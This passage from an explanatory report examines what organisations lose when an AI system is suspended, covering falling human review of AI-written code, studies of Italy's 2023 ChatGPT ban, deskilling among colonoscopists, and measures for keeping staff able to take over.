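They might also know that code less well. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Losing AI would therefore remove both the main author of the code and its most frequent reviewer. The company did not reverse changes more often as human review declined, so there was no obvious drop in quality while the AI was running. The study did not test how quickly people could repair code that nobody had examined closely.

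Open-source projects for AI research show a partly similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used human review as a rough measure of human attention in 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI, a rate that barely changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. People were least likely to review work by what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many AI agents at once. The share of their work that was reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. If colleagues still check most contributors' code, the problem is concentrated in the projects that depend most on AI.

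In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, a newspaper column prompted by the Fable 5 suspension, Lee imagines a traveller whose bank's AI assistant stops working while checking a suspicious transaction. Bank staff used to handle such calls, so people could take the work back. They could do so that day only if the bank still employs enough of them and gives them access to the necessary systems.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

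On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service returned late that month. The sudden block let economists compare Italian software developers with those in neighbouring countries who still had access, but the results of the three main analyses conflict.

The first became widely known for finding that developers' output halved. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, halved, and only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. In the first two working days, these developers' daily chance of publishing a release fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and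 it returned to normal over the next three. The developers' total activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation.

The researchers replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain, expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of output. Developers with newer accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks), but this result was only weakly significant.

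Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT sometimes gave beginners wrong answers that took time to find and fix. It may also have distracted them. Beginners' improvement without ChatGPT shrank within days, so it is weak evidence of what a long suspension would do.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months, from eight weeks before it to four weeks after. They compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal and found that losing ChatGPT cut output, measured by new projects, code changes and pull requests, by 6.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. Uptake of new programming languages was also 8.4% lower.

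Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to see the effect, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their explanation is reasonable, and their longer period is a better guide to a suspension that lasts weeks. But a longer period also leaves more time for other changes in Italy to affect the results. Both studies average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT, so the loss among actual users was probably larger, just as the loss of Vioxx was larger for its users than for people with joint pain overall.

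Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were an estimated 52 percentage points higher on Google's scale than they would have been without the ban. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week, while use of its ordinary entry points hardly changed.

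People who look for a way around a block probably lack a good enough substitute. Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI's technology, and the new chatbots Claude and Bard. They could also write the code themselves. Some still looked for a way back to ChatGPT, which suggests that these alternatives did not give them what they wanted. The searches are weak evidence of how many people felt this way, because the data do not count users and a VPN took only minutes to set up. People may prefer that small effort to learning a new tool, even one that is nearly as good.

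Evasion also limits what we can infer from the ban about a future suspension. Developers who got round it kept the benefit of ChatGPT, so the studies underestimate the effect of losing it. Their continued use also left in place whatever harm the regulator wanted to prevent. A VPN would not have helped Fable 5's users, because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone. A suspension by the company that runs the model therefore removes more of the harm than a national block does, but users who lack a substitute also lose more.

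Italy banned ChatGPT only four months after its release, when few people could have built their work around it. By 2026, AI had written most of the code at He and colleagues' company, and a similar ban there would probably cause a loss far greater than 6.4%.

Unplanned outages give users even less time to adapt. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just published news, which suggests that some investors used ChatGPT to interpret it. Those investors could have read the news themselves, but evidently some waited or traded less. An outage of a few hours cannot show whether they would have gone back to their old methods if the outage had lasted a month.

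### Where losing the AI costs little

In some jobs people would barely notice losing the AI system. Experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found no more polyps with AI than without it. Zhou's department at Stanford tried an AI system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without, a difference that was not significant. The department stopped using the system, and it needed no substitute because its doctors were already doing the job as well alone.

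Other evidence favours the AI more. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues wonder whether part of that gap arose because using AI had made doctors worse at working without it. In their own data, the detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterwards, over the same months, it was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without.

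If those differences are real, the benefit B in the decision rule depends on when it is measured. Suspending the AI would at first lower detection by 2.9 percentage points, from 25.3% to 22.4%, even though doctors had detected more than 25.3% before they had it. A regulator could therefore see a real loss from suspending a product that had brought no gain when it was introduced. That loss would be worth accepting only if doctors regained their old skill, as the Norwegian results suggest they might.

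Software is a weaker example than it once was of work that people can take over when an AI system is suspended. He et al. cite a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, but their own data show large gains with later tools. A company that tested its dependence on AI a year or two ago should test it again.

### Keeping people ready to take over

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or by using simulators if that was impossible. Doctors have made similar proposals for AI. In a letter that shares the title of the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended scheduled periods without AI, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. They considered some loss of unaided skill acceptable if doctors made good use of the attention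 they saved and hospitals preserved the abilities people need when the AI fails. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov called for sessions without AI for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search the bowel systematically.

None of them had tested these measures, and the Polish study is a reason for doubt. Its doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without AI after it was introduced, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the drop, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it. Separate checks would at least have revealed the drop, so the centres could respond. They also cost less than changing how doctors work.

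Practice costs output while the AI is available. If developers spent one working day in ten without AI, a company would lose

0.1 × (1 − 1 / g)

of its output, which is 3% if g is 1.46 and 5% if it is 2.09. For experienced colonoscopists who gain nothing from AI, the cost is zero. For inexperienced ones, the Norwegian figures imply that patients examined on AI-off days would be less likely to have a polyp found, so a simulator would be a better place to practise.

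Training days preserve employees' skills, but they cannot restore the output of a company that used AI to halve its workforce. Such a company can keep more people than it needs in normal times, arrange to bring back former employees or contractors at short notice, or decide in advance which work it would drop. Keeping extra staff is the most reliable option and the most expensive, because the company gives up much of the saving that led it to adopt AI. A competitor that keeps no reserve will have lower costs until its AI system is suspended.

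Deciding which work to drop during a suspension is much cheaper. The EU's rules for banks already allow an exit plan that brings the work in-house. Such a plan would be more credible if it stated how much of the work the remaining staff could do without AI, ideally based on a one-day trial. A bank might find that its staff could handle every fraud call but few routine enquiries, and could then keep people trained for urgent calls.

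Companies also need people who understand the work the AI has produced. In software, this is a reason to keep human reviewers on the most important code even when an automated reviewer has approved it. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after AI arrived, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Asking people to review everything would probably produce more approvals without comment, so a company would do better to reserve human review for the code that would cause the most trouble if nobody understood it.
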